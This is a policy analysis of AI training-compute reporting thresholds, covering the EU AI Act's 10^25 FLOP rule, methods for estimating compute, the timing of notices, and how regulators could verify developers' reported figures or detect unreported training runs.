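The estimates are rough. Epoch AI considers the estimates it labels "confident" accurate to within a factor of three, "likely" ones to within a factor of ten, and "speculative" ones to within a factor of 30. Even if all 25 numerical estimates were accurate to within a factor of three, 13 of the 23 that lie between 10^25 and 10^26 could actually be below the lower threshold, and nine could be above the higher one. Only Grok-2, at 3 × 10^25, would certainly be between the two. A factor of three overstates the uncertainty for a few models, such as Llama 3.1 405B, for which Meta published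 the model's size and the amount of training data.

When developers disclose too little, Epoch AI often estimates a model's training compute from its test scores. It checked this method on models whose compute it knew and found an average error of a factor of 2.2. For Qwen-2.5 72B, the method gave 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP when the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24, which would have wrongly put the model above the EU's threshold. These estimates also aren't evidence that compute predicts capability, because the method assumes it does.

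Public information about newer models is worse. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train the largest language models grows about fivefold a year. Grok 4 came out in July 2025, so on that trend someone would have trained a model with about 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP by mid-2026. Either growth has slowed or the public does not know about the largest runs. If the public does not know about them, officials would learn more from a reporting rule now than they would have in 2024.

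### Forecasts of how many models will qualify

A regulator needs to estimate how many notices to expect. Erben and colleagues predicted how many models in total would exceed 10^25 FLOP by August 2025, January 2026 and August 2026. Across the three dates, the interval ran from 25 to 2,007 models. The top figure is presumably for August 2026, since a running total can't fall.

Epoch AI's list stops at releases from mid-2025, close to the first of those dates. It contains 33 models, and Epoch AI could not rule out another 22, so the total is between 33 and 55. The actual number was therefore near the bottom of the predicted range, at least among publicly known models. Including unannounced models would raise the number, as would counting each fine-tuned version separately, which Epoch AI does not do.

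The count does not test the forecast for August 2026, but the forecast's interval is already too wide to help officials decide how many people to hire or where to put the threshold. It includes both 25 models, few enough for officials to study each one, and 2,000, which is too many for that.

Other forecasts are narrower but depend heavily on their assumptions. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, estimates that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10^25 by the end of 2028. If so, the JRC study's upper figure for 2026 was far too high. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects about 10 notable models above the higher threshold of 10^26 by the start of 2026, 30 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030.

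Epoch AI's figure for 2027 falls to about 10 if investment levels off and only one or two developers keep building the largest models, and rises to about 80 if investment booms and spreads to more companies. The number of notices therefore depends largely on business decisions that regulators don't control. The projection covers only publicly announced models that meet Epoch AI's criteria for importance, such as wide use or record performance. Epoch AI says the full number of published models could easily be four times as high for thresholds far below the largest runs.

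These numbers directly affect precision, the share of reported runs that the regulator needed to know about. Suppose the runs it needed to know about were the 20 most advanced models, all above 10^25. With 33 models over the threshold, precision would be 61%. With 103 it would be 19%, and with 306 about 7%. Officials could probably handle 306 reports if each were only a short notice, but they could not evaluate that many models thoroughly.

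### Raising, lowering or indexing the threshold

Erben and colleagues recommended raising the EU threshold to 10^26 because they thought 10^25 would catch too many models for the regulator to assess. The higher threshold fits their aim of selecting 10 to 20 models, though perhaps only for a year or two. Epoch AI's projection implies about 20 new notable models above 10^26 in 2026 alone.

The case for lowering the threshold is that better algorithms make smaller runs more capable. Heim and Koessler also give reasons for raising it. Tests may show that models just above the threshold pose little risk, or society may become better at withstanding attacks and failures. The right direction depends on whether the regulator wants to monitor every model with a specific dangerous capability, which would require lowering the threshold over time, or to see what is coming next from the leading developers,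 which would require raising it.

The JRC study sets out three ways to make the adjustment.

| Method | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamic threshold | A formula ties the threshold to the largest runs, for example at a tenth of the largest known run | Developers can't plan far ahead, and a leading company could influence the threshold by what it discloses |
| Regular review | Officials and outside experts reconsider the threshold once or twice a year | Companies can time their runs around the review, and the technology may change between reviews |
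| Ongoing assessment | A permanent expert body can change the threshold when the evidence changes | The body needs staff and money, and companies face unexpected changes |

With Grok 4 as the largest known run, setting the threshold at a tenth of the largest run would put it at 5 × 10^25. Only Grok 4, Grok-3, Claude Opus 4, GPT-4.5 and Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth have estimates clearly above that, and two more models are right at the threshold. Some of the eight models on Epoch AI's list without a figure would probably qualify too. The total would be close to the study's target of 10 to 20, and the formula requires no forecast. But the regulator would have to know the size of the largest run, which a reporting rule is partly meant to reveal. A company that concealed its largest run would keep the threshold low for everyone else.

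Erben and colleagues lean towards ongoing assessment, although their summary recommends reviews twice a year. The two can be combined. Compute grows four to five times a year, so each six-monthly review would need to allow for it to roughly double before the next one. Publishing the expected range in advance would help companies planning runs of several months.

The Commission does not appear to have decided to change the EU threshold. It can do so through a delegated act, which does not require a new law. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany wanted the threshold raised to reduce the burden on their companies, and that the Commission would brief member states that September. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) later reported that an internal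 note listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for 2026.

In April, however, Bertuzzi (2026) found in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission had still not committed to updating the threshold, though tens of models were expected to cross it in the following months. A summary of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, mentions no change to the threshold. In September, Ansari still listed 10^25 as the threshold in force. The original threshold therefore seems to have been in place when the Commission gained its power to impose fines in August 2026.

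### Should company size count as well?

Some proposals combine the compute threshold with a company-size threshold. A rule that requires a company to meet both covers fewer training runs than a compute threshold alone, while a rule that requires only one of the two covers more.

Anthropic proposed the narrower version in its June 2026 policy framework. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the framework would cover developers of very large models only if their yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or their yearly AI research budget exceeds $1 billion. Anthropic later circulated a draft federal bill based on the framework. It would require safety testing, public reports and regular reviews by outside evaluators, so complying would be much more burdensome than sending a notice.

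David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump, criticized the draft in October 2026. In a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he asked whether 10^25 FLOP was still the frontier. He accepted that some of the bill's ideas might be reasonable for true frontier companies, but said that as written it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley and harm start-ups. In August, Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) had reported a broader version of this complaint, in which Sacks accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture", meaning it was using fear of AI to obtain rules only it could easily follow.

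Sacks is right that 10^25 FLOP no longer marks the frontier. The largest known run is about 50 times that size, and start-ups such as Inflection and Mistral had passed the threshold by 2024. If the bill keeps the company-size test, which Baker Botts attributes to the framework and not to the draft itself, start-ups with modest revenue and research spending would be exempt however large their models. Without the test, Sacks's warning about start-ups is plausible, because a run of 10^25 FLOP costs only tens of millions of dollars.

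Company size has advantages as a trigger. Accountants already measure revenue and research spending, and neither depends on how a developer divides its computing between training and use. Epoch AI's article with Google DeepMind staff also suggests regulating at the level of the organisation, although Google has an obvious interest in the outcome.

For early warning, though, a size test would exempt some of the companies that officials know least about. A new developer with wealthy backers might train a very capable model before earning any revenue, and it could spend $900 million a year and still stay under the research limit. The burden on start-ups is a good reason to exempt them from audits and outside evaluations, but a much weaker reason to exempt them from reporting if they only have to send an email at first. A legislature could therefore require a notice from anyone above the compute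 threshold and reserve the expensive duties for large companies. California's SB 53 and the federal FRONTIER Act already vary their duties by company size in a similar way, but neither requires this notice.

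## Measuring training compute and reporting it in time

Whatever threshold a government sets, developers have to count their own compute to find out whether they must report. The two standard methods of counting sometimes give results that differ by a factor of two. Developers also need to know which computation counts toward a model's total, and they need an estimate early enough for the notice to be useful.

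### Two ways to count

The hardware method starts from the chips. The guidelines that the European Commission published in 2025 give the formula

C = N × L × H × U,

where C is the total in FLOP, N the number of chips, L the time in seconds, H each chip's peak speed in operations per second, and U the utilisation, or the share of that peak the chips actually achieve. Utilisation in language-model training is typically between 20% and 60%, according to Erben and colleagues, because chips spend time waiting for data or for other calculations to finish.

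The parameter method starts from the model:

C ≈ 6 × P × D,

where P is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data. The model performs about two operations per parameter to process each token, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. Some models use only part of their network for each token, and for these P should include only the active parameters. If a model had 600 billion parameters but used 40 billion at a time, counting all of them would overstate its compute 15-fold.

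Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The parameter method gives

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

A more detailed count by Erben and colleagues, which includes the extra computation that long texts require, comes to 4.06 × 10^25, about 7% more. The difference is small because Meta trained mostly on passages of about 8,000 tokens and used very long texts for only about 5% of the training.

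Meta used 16,384 of Nvidia's H100 chips, each with a peak speed of about 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second. The hardware formula therefore gives the time the run should have taken at different levels of utilisation.

| Assumed utilisation | Chip-hours needed for 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP | Days on 16,384 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 53 million | 136 |
| 40% | 27 million | 68 |
| 60% | 18 million | 45 |

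Large training runs usually last two to four months, so the parameter estimate is plausible, but chip-hour records allow a much tighter check. If the records showed 30 million chip-hours, utilisation would have been 36%, which is normal. If they showed 10 million, it would have been 107%, which is impossible, so either the records or the estimate would have to be wrong.

### How much the error matters

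Erben and colleagues compared the two methods on 23 models and found that the results differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. They put the maximum difference at about a factor of two, but the results varied enough that a few pairs probably differed by more.

Some of the error comes from choosing the wrong peak speed. An H100 can perform about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. A developer that trains in 8-bit but enters the 16-bit speed, with the same utilisation, will report about half the compute it used. Hardware failures matter much less. A chip failed about every three hours while Meta was training Llama 3, but this reduced utilisation by only an estimated 1%.

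Suppose the parameter method gives 8 × 10^24 FLOP for a run and the hardware method gives 1.6 × 10^25. Under the AI Act, the developer would have to notify the Commission on the second figure but not on the first. The European Commission's guidelines let developers use any method they believe is accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. These two estimates can't both be that accurate, because the true value would be at most 1.04 × 10^25 if the first were and at least 1.12 × 10^25 if the second were. A developer that had calculated both would know that at least one was outside the margin. But the guidelines require only one estimate, and a developer that had calculated only the lower figure would have no reason to doubt it.

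Erben and colleagues would require both estimates and use their geometric mean, which is the square root of their product. Here that is 1.13 × 10^25, so the developer would have to report. Requiring both estimates seems worth the small extra effort, and it would also help officials detect false figures.

An estimate within the permitted margin of error can still put a training run on the wrong side of the threshold. The Commission therefore expects developers below the threshold to keep monitoring their compute during and after training, and to notify the Commission if the total exceeds it.

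A twofold error in estimated compute could move Huawei's Pangu Ultra or Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B across the EU threshold, but not GPT-4.5 or Grok 4. To be safe, a government could ask for a one-line notice from anyone whose estimate exceeded half the threshold, though it would then receive more notices.

### What belongs in the total

The AI Act refers to "cumulative" compute, so someone has to decide which of a developer's computing jobs to add up. As a general rule, the European Commission's guidelines count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, and they also address particular cases.

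| Computing used for | Does it count? |
|---|---|
| Pre-training and fine-tuning | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that stays private | Yes, including discarded samples |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Training the larger "teacher" model used in distillation | No |
| Training a reward model, which scores answers during later training | No |
| Failed experiments and exploratory research | No |
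| Safety tests and other evaluations | No |
| Training earlier models whose weights the developer merges or reuses | Yes |
| Later updates by the same developer | Yes |

The computing used to generate synthetic data can push a model over the threshold. Microsoft generated much of the training text for its phi-4 model with OpenAI's GPT-4o, and Epoch AI estimates that this took about a quarter as much computing as phi-4's pre-training, which it considers an unusually high share. Adding a quarter to a run of 8.5 × 10^24 FLOP would bring it to 1.06 × 10^25, over the threshold. A developer that rents another company's model to generate the text has to estimate the computing used, because it can't measure it on its own chips.

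Under the exemption for public data, a developer could lower its compute total by publishing its synthetic text, even though the model would learn the same from it. Few companies, however, would probably give valuable data to competitors just to avoid a notice. The Commission justifies the exemption by saying that developers may be unable to distinguish published synthetic text from other public data.

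Erben and colleagues would instead exclude the compute used to generate data that other developers could reuse, and count the compute used to generate data specifically for the model in training, though they acknowledge that the AI Act lists synthetic data generation. Their example is AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself. It used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to generate each move and only about 10^11 to train on it, so counting only the training would have missed more than 99% of the compute. Language models that learn from their own attempts at a problem raise the same difficulty to a lesser degree.

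The largest omission is probably the compute used to train the teacher model in distillation. Meta made its smaller Llama 4 models partly by training them to imitate the much larger Behemoth, but under the guidelines, Behemoth's training would not count towards their totals. This is reasonable in some ways, since one teacher can train many students, and a developer that distils another company's model may not know how much compute its training used. If the teacher is on the EU market, the Commission should hear about it anyway. But a developer might keep a huge teacher for internal research and release only a small student below the threshold, and the Commission might then receive no notice of either.

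Leaving out failed experiments is easier to defend, because people learn from them but the model doesn't. It is less clear how to count compute for models built from earlier ones. Suppose a developer joined ten models, each trained with 10^25 FLOP, into a "mixture of experts", which uses only some of its component networks for each token. The guidelines appear to require the sum, 10^26. Erben and colleagues would count only the largest, 10^25, because such a model may draw on existing capabilities without adding new ones, though they admit that developers could use this to hide compute. If the developer instead merged the models' weights into a single set, Erben and colleagues would also use the sum, counting any shared starting model only once.

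The Commission considers a model's lifecycle to begin at the start of the large pre-training run, and later updates by the same developer count as part of the same model. A model can therefore cross the threshold long after its release. Once the developer has notified the Commission, further updates do not appear to require a new notice, so one notice could cover years of improvements.

The rule is looser for companies that further train someone else's model. According to the European Commission, such a company normally becomes a provider with its own duties only if it uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. This exempts the many businesses that make small adjustments. But a third of Llama 3.1 405B's compute is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, so a company could use 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP to further train a model of that size, more than the entire EU threshold, and have no duty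 to notify.

A developer may also need less than a third of the original compute to transform a model. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek's R1-Zero scored 10% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, before its reasoning training and 71% afterwards. That training took a fifth as much compute as pre-training, so another company doing it would have stayed under the one-third limit.

These counting rules from July 2025 probably still apply. In May 2026, the official page for the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) still gave the 2025 date. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) dates the guidelines to 28 April 2026 in one place and 18 July 2026 in another, which might suggest a revision, but it describes the same 10^23 criterion as the 2025 text, and the Commission published the original on 18 July 2025. The amendment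 to the AI Act that took effect in July 2026 did not change the timetable for the provisions on general-purpose models, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

### When a developer knows its compute

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that its model will cross the threshold. Erben and colleagues describe six points at which a developer's knowledge improves, though their timing is approximate and varies between companies.

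| Point | Timing | What the developer knows | Uncertainty about compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure planning | 3–12 months before training | Early design ideas, approximate model size, the most computing it could use | Very high |
| Architectural design | 1–3 months before | Model design, rough parameter count, amount of data | Substantial |
| Scaling experiments | 2–6 weeks before | A design and settings tested in small trial runs | Moderate |
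| Resource commitment | Days to 2 weeks before | Final configuration and reserved hardware | Low |
| Start of training | Day 0 | First measurements of actual use | Low |
| Completion | Usually 2–6 months after the start | The final total | Only measurement error |

They favour notice at the fourth point, when the developer commits its resources. By then the developer has a reliable estimate of the training compute but has not yet spent most of the money. Notice at the planning stage would give officials more time, but some of the runs would change drastically or never happen. Notice at completion would be accurate but too late to prevent anything.

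Their advice on exact timing is inconsistent. The table puts the commitment between a few days and two weeks before training, while their summary recommends a first notice three to four weeks before, a fuller one after training, and another when the model is final. The difference of a week or two determines whether officials hear about a run before it starts.

### Whether the notice leaves time to act

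The European Commission tells providers to estimate their compute before the large pre-training run begins, and to notify the Commission within two weeks if the estimate exceeds the threshold. If a developer commits its hardware and makes its estimate ten days before training, then takes the full two weeks, the notice will arrive four days into the run. Even if the developer does both two weeks ahead, the notice could arrive on the day training starts. The law also requires notice "without delay", so a company with a finished estimate arguably shouldn't wait, but officials can't count on receiving the notice before the deadline.

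This is too late for anything officials want done before training, such as better protection against theft of the model. An earlier commitment would help only a little. If it came four weeks before training and the developer took two weeks to notify officials, they would have two weeks to read the notice, ask questions and persuade the company to change its plans.

The notice is more useful for preparing to test the model. Erben and colleagues give the example of a regulator that needs four weeks to set up an evaluation. If a notice arrived two weeks into a two-month run, the regulator would still have about six and a half weeks before training ended, and more before release. It would also need enough staff. The Commission's evaluation unit had 36 in July 2026, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). If each evaluation occupied four of them,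 the unit could work on nine models at once only if its staff did no other work.

Officials also need to know when training will end. The guidelines specifically call for the compute estimate, to two significant figures, and an explanation of how the provider made it, but they don't list an expected completion date. Erben and colleagues would add one, along with the number and type of chips, the expected utilisation, and the shortest and longest likely duration. Developers can supply a completion date with almost no effort, and without it the regulator can't tell which of several models to prepare for first.

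Resource commitment is a strange trigger for the largest runs. A company planning to use 2 × 10^26 FLOP could be wrong by a factor of ten and still exceed the EU threshold, so as soon as it plans the infrastructure, perhaps six months ahead, it knows that it will have to notify. Only a company close to the threshold needs to know its final configuration to be sure. The Commission could require notice once the low end of a developer's estimate exceeds 10^25 FLOP. Officials would then hear first about the largest runs, which are probably the ones they most want to know about. The American proposal, with its six-month look-ahead, came closer to this.

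Such a rule would not help with models that cross the threshold late. A developer might plan a run of 9 × 10^24 FLOP, finish it, and then decide to add reasoning training that takes the total past 10^25. The Commission would hear about the model months after the run began and perhaps only days before release. Reasoning training can produce large gains from little compute, so the models reported this late may include some of those that improve the most.

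### Training without a clear beginning or end

All six points assume that a developer plans a run, carries it out and stops. Erben and colleagues expect that developers may instead keep training a model indefinitely, adding new data and skills as they go. Compute would then build up gradually, with no single moment when the developer commits its resources.

Suppose a model has used 6 × 10^24 FLOP and its developer adds 5 × 10^23 every week. The model will reach the EU threshold in eight weeks. A company that approved the whole budget at the start knew then that it would have to notify. A company whose managers decide each Friday whether to continue may not know until the last week, and a notice sent two weeks later would arrive after the model had crossed the threshold. The second company could lawfully give about two months' less warning for the same model.

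Erben and colleagues suggest triggering the duty when a developer adopts a training programme it expects to exceed the threshold within a set period. That would cover the first company but not the second, which could truthfully say it had no such programme. A regulator could avoid arguments about what managers intended by requiring forecasts at fixed intervals, as BIS proposed to do quarterly. It could also require a new notice each time a model's total compute doubled, so that officials would learn of major additions to models they already knew about.

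## Checking reported figures and finding unreported runs

A developer can report a false compute figure or fail to report a run at all. Officials who doubt a figure already know the company and the model, so they can ask for records. If nobody has reported the run, they first need evidence that it happened, which usually has to come from someone other than the developer.

Governments have built little to check reported figures or find unreported runs. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found that the EU, the US and the UK all relied on figures supplied by companies and had no independent technical way to verify them.

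### Checking a reported figure

Officials could compare the developer's own estimates with each other, with electricity use, or with a cloud provider's records.

| Check | Data needed | Accuracy | Legal power in the EU | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware estimate against parameter estimate | Model size, training tokens, number and type of chips, duration, utilisation | Honest estimates can differ by a factor of two | Articles 53 and 91 of the AI Act, for information from the developer | Whether the developer falsified the inputs to both |
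| Energy use | Metered electricity, type of chip | Within about a factor of three if utilisation is unknown | The same articles for the developer's figures; probably a further power for a utility's meter readings | Which job in the building used the electricity |
| Cloud records | Allocation logs, invoices, usage data | Good for chip-hours; only an upper limit for a single run | Uncertain, and weak where the provider is outside the EU | Work on other providers' chips or the developer's own |

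Suppose a developer reports training a model with 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP, which is under the EU threshold, and the AI Office asks for the model's documentation. The developer states that the model has 100 billion parameters and was trained on 13 trillion tokens, which gives 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP by the parameter method. It also reports using 8,000 H100 chips for 30 days at 35% utilisation, which gives 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP by the hardware method. An official divides the larger estimate by the smaller and gets about 1.1, so the two agree well.

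Erben and colleagues would treat a gap of more than a factor of ten as evidence that the developer has broken the rules, but they draw no conclusion about gaps between twofold and tenfold. A fivefold gap is still much larger than measurement error normally explains, so it seems a good enough reason to ask for the inputs behind both estimates.

Agreement between the estimates doesn't rule out fraud, as Erben and colleagues warn, because the developer supplies the inputs to both. Suppose the developer in the example really trained for 60 days on 26 trillion tokens. The run would have used about 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, well over the threshold. But if the developer reported half the actual duration and half the actual amount of data, the two estimates would still differ by only a factor of 1.1. The comparison is better at catching honest mistakes, such as using the wrong chip speed, and careless false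 statements.

Electricity use offers a partly separate check. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) estimate in *How to Catch a GPU* that a facility with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts, or one kilowatt per chip. At that rate, 8,000 chips would use about 5,800 megawatt-hours in 30 days. If the meter showed 11,500 megawatt-hours, the developer must have used more chips, run them for longer, or shared the building with other work.

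Converting the electricity into FLOP is much less precise. The higher reading corresponds to about 11.5 million chip-hours, or 8.2 × 10^24 FLOP at 20% utilisation and 2.5 × 10^25 at 60%. The official would have good reason to doubt the reported duration but couldn't tell from the meter alone whether the run crossed the threshold.

The electricity figure in a developer's documentation may be "known or estimated". A reading from the utility or the data-centre operator would add independent evidence, but an estimate the developer calculated from the chip-hours it has already reported would not.

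### Using cloud providers' records

A cloud provider's records are the best of these checks for a developer that rents its chips, because another company produces them and has a commercial reason to get them right. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) sets out a procedure for auditing these records. The procedure is meant to enforce possible limits on how much computing foreign cloud companies may sell, but it would work equally well for checking reports.

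The provider gathers its allocation logs and its billing or usage records for each customer, then applies the hardware method to each job. If it hasn't measured utilisation, it can assume a standard value or estimate one from power use. It then adds up each customer's jobs, checks the total against the chip-hours on the customer's bills, and sends the results to the government or an accredited auditor twice a year. In the example above, the bills would show 8,000 chips for 60 days, and the official would know the developer had understated the duration.

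These records show how much computing a customer used in total, which may be far more than its largest training run used. A company that rented 16,384 H100s for a year at 40% utilisation would use about 2 × 10^26 FLOP. Its largest run might use only 4 × 10^25 FLOP, with the rest going to experiments and answering users' questions. The total is therefore more useful for ruling out a large run than for proving one. If a customer used less than 10^25 FLOP in total, it can't have done a training run above the EU threshold on that provider's chips during the period.

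A provider trying to distinguish training from other work can look at the hardware a customer reserved. Using tens of thousands of chips on a fast network for weeks suggests a large training run. Software can also classify jobs by their use of power, memory and network. Ansari reports that such software recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model, but researchers had not systematically tested it on customers trying to mislead it.

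Software with that accuracy may also produce mostly false alarms if training runs are rare. Suppose a provider had 1,000 large jobs, of which 10 were training runs, and the software misjudged 5% of each kind. It would flag nine or ten of the training runs along with about 50 other jobs. An official could follow up on a list that short, but a flag alone would be poor evidence against a customer.

Splitting work among several providers weakens these checks because each provider's records cover only part of it. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that cloud companies share information about customers, as banks do to detect fraud. They rate the audits as moderately effective, but they base this rating on their own judgment rather than a trial.

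The legal obstacles are probably greater than the technical ones. Erben and colleagues report that about 75% of data centres are outside Europe, so the Commission would often need another government's help or would have to enforce European law abroad. They suggest that developers could instead voluntarily ask their cloud providers for records to prove that they have complied. Honest developers would be the most willing to do this, but if most of them did, officials would at least know to look more closely at any developer that refused.

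Some developers are also cloud providers. Google, for example, trains models and rents out computing, so its cloud records and its compute report would come from the same company. Internal logs are still useful, because an employee would have to alter many entries consistently to support a false total. But they aren't independent evidence unless an outside auditor has access to the underlying systems.

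### Finding out who could have trained a model

The search for unreported runs can start with the companies with enough computing power to carry one out. Under a know-your-customer rule, a cloud provider must establish who its large customers are, who owns or controls them, and perhaps what they want the computing power for. Banks must make similar checks to prevent money laundering, and export law already requires chip sellers to make some checks.

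Ansari describes a proposal that would make these records more useful for compute reporting. A cloud provider would add up each customer's chip-hours, without looking at the customer's data or code, and receive a warning when the total reached a set fraction of the legal threshold. If the threshold were 10^25 FLOP, reaching it would take about seven million chip-hours on H100s at 40% utilisation, so a warning set at half the threshold would come at about 3.5 million. Officials could then check whether the customer had sent a notice, possibly while the run was still under way.

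Avellar and Grunewald propose automating a similar comparison for chip exports. Software would match exporters' customer reports against licences and shipping records, then flag any large customer with no report. A compute regulator could match cloud customers against its notices in the same way. If the ownership data were incomplete or out of date, it would still miss customers whose real owners were hidden behind other companies.

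Cloud records also leave out companies that train on their own chips. A register of large clusters, built from reports like those Biden's order required, would include them. Without such reports, EU officials could begin with public announcements, such as Meta's statement that it was acquiring 350,000 H100s. Erben and colleagues also propose requiring chip sellers to disclose large transactions.

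Public research already shows who owns most AI chips. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that owned them. It attributed another 1.1 million to China and the remaining 3.4 million to smaller known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect further work to trace many of those 3.4 million, which would leave roughly a million chips unaccounted for.

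Locating the chips is harder. Epoch AI had identified facilities holding only 15% of them, although it looked only for large, visible sites. Sales records also lose detail as chips change hands. Avellar and Grunewald note that a few large distributors supply many small resellers around the world, and suggest a central register of serial numbers and owners.

Knowing who owns the clusters still helps a regulator a lot, because owning one is lawful and few companies have one large enough for a large run. BIS could have asked each company it expected to cover every year for a list of large runs, or a signed statement that there had been none. This wouldn't expose a company determined to lie, but a false statement is easier to prove and punish than a failure to report that the company blames on misunderstanding the rule.

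### Estimating how many runs are missing

If a regulator has two separate lists of runs, it can use the overlap to estimate how many appear on neither. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in a similar way, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next.

Suppose companies reported 20 training runs last year, cloud records showed 15, and 12 runs appeared in both. Twelve of the 15 runs in the cloud records, or 80%, had been reported. If companies reported 80% of all runs, then the 20 reports represent a total of 25:

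20 × 15 ÷ 12 = 25.

| | In cloud records | Not in cloud records | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Not reported | 3 | about 2 | about 5 |
| Total | 15 | about 10 | about 25 |

The regulator knows of 23 different runs, so about two are missing from both lists. Finding the three runs that appeared only in the cloud records may be the most useful result of the exercise, and the regulator should contact the companies behind them.

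The calculation works only if the lists are independent, meaning that runs in the cloud records are no more or less likely to be reported than other runs. In practice the lists probably aren't independent, because a well-known company that rents from a large cloud provider is likely to appear in both, while a secretive company with its own data centre may appear in neither. If there were ten unreported runs on privately owned clusters in addition to the 25, the lists and their overlap would be unchanged, so the formula would still give 25 when the true total was 35. The regulator would think that companies had reported 80% of runs, when they had reported only 57%.

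The estimate can also be too high. If developers were less likely to file because they assumed their cloud provider had already told the government, the overlap would shrink and the estimate would rise. Poor matching has the same effect. If officials failed to match two of the 12 shared runs because they were listed under different names, the overlap would fall to ten and the estimate would rise to 30.

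Even with independent lists, the estimate is uncertain because the numbers are so small. A standard calculation gives a plausible range from 23, the number of runs already known, to about 28. The regulator also has to use the same threshold and period for both lists, or it will count some runs that only one of them could have included.

It would help to estimate the total separately for companies that rent chips and companies that own them. Owners have no cloud records, so the regulator would need a different second list for them, such as clusters it had identified from chip sales. Dependence between the lists is more likely to make the estimate too low than too high, so I would treat 25 as closer to a minimum than a best guess.

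### Satellites, electricity, test scores and employees

Satellite images can reveal large data centres without anyone's cooperation. Koopmanschap and Barten consider them reliable above about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100s. Facilities of that size usually have large cooling towers or chillers, which look unusual beside a fairly small building. A facility with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital or hotel.

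The 10-megawatt figure comes from a single analysis, in which Joshua Clymer's software for recognising data centres in images found all those above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed every one below. This shows that detection is possible at that size, but smaller sites may still be detectable, especially by an intelligence agency. Koopmanschap and Barten also can't rule out a deliberately hidden facility with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

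The limit on satellite detection matters more for the EU threshold than for the American one. At 40% utilisation, 10,000 H100s would take about 29 days to reach the EU threshold of 10^25 operations and almost ten months to reach the American threshold of 10^26. A site half that size, which satellites might miss, could reach the EU threshold in about two months but would need more than a year and a half to reach the American one.

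Electricity records can narrow the search for unreported runs because data centres tend to draw a high, steady load, but so do cryptocurrency mines and some factories. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, many of which presumably do no AI training. Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring would misidentify other work as training. Until someone measures this, electricity records can justify asking what a building is used for, but they aren't evidence of an unreported run.

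Officials can estimate the training compute of a model that is already available from its performance. They test the model, estimate the error rate that would produce such scores, and estimate the compute needed to reach that error rate. Erben and colleagues suggest using this method for spot checks on models that are supposedly well below the threshold. The method requires no confidential information, but Epoch AI's estimates of this kind were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and a distilled model could mislead officials further. A surprisingly high score therefore justifies a request for documentation, but not a finding that the developer has broken the law.

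Employees can sometimes provide information that none of these methods can, such as evidence that managers knew a figure was false. Article 87 of the AI Act extends the protections of the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive to people who report breaches of the Act. Erben and colleagues want employees of both developers and cloud providers to have secure ways to report, anonymously if they choose, but leave open whether the directive is enough. It may do little to reassure an engineer who works for an American company in the United States.

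Whistleblowing requires few resources from the regulator and can expose both false figures and missing reports. But officials can't infer anything from a year without a complaint, since employees may be afraid to speak or may not know what their company has told the government.

### How ready is verification on the chip itself?

Hardware could in principle record a training run as it happens, so that a regulator would not have to rely on documents. Ansari rated 20 hardware-related methods by how close they were to practical use in April 2026. The ones most relevant to compute reporting were:

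| Readiness | Methods |
|---|---|
| Usable now | Cloud billing and usage records; recognition of training on cooperative clouds; rough power monitoring; on-site inspection |
| Near-term: needs engineering but no basic research | Customer checks; chip registers; software that checks a chip's location |
| Needs research and development | Counting operations on the chip; cryptographic proof of training; proof of a job's properties from a protected area of the chip |

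Location checking is the chip-based method closest to wide use. A trusted server sends a chip a coded challenge and measures how long the reply takes. Since no signal can travel faster than light, a quick reply shows that the chip is nearby. Avellar and Grunewald put the cost of a server network at $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, which is small for a chip company.

On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require some overseas cloud providers to use its Fleet Intelligence software, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. The software verifies which chips a provider has and where they are, for audits by the US Commerce Department. Nvidia says a program on the customer's machines sends monitoring data to its servers, and that the service confirms each chip's identity cryptographically. The service already covers more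 than 100,000 chips, about half a percent of the 20.2 million in Epoch AI's count.

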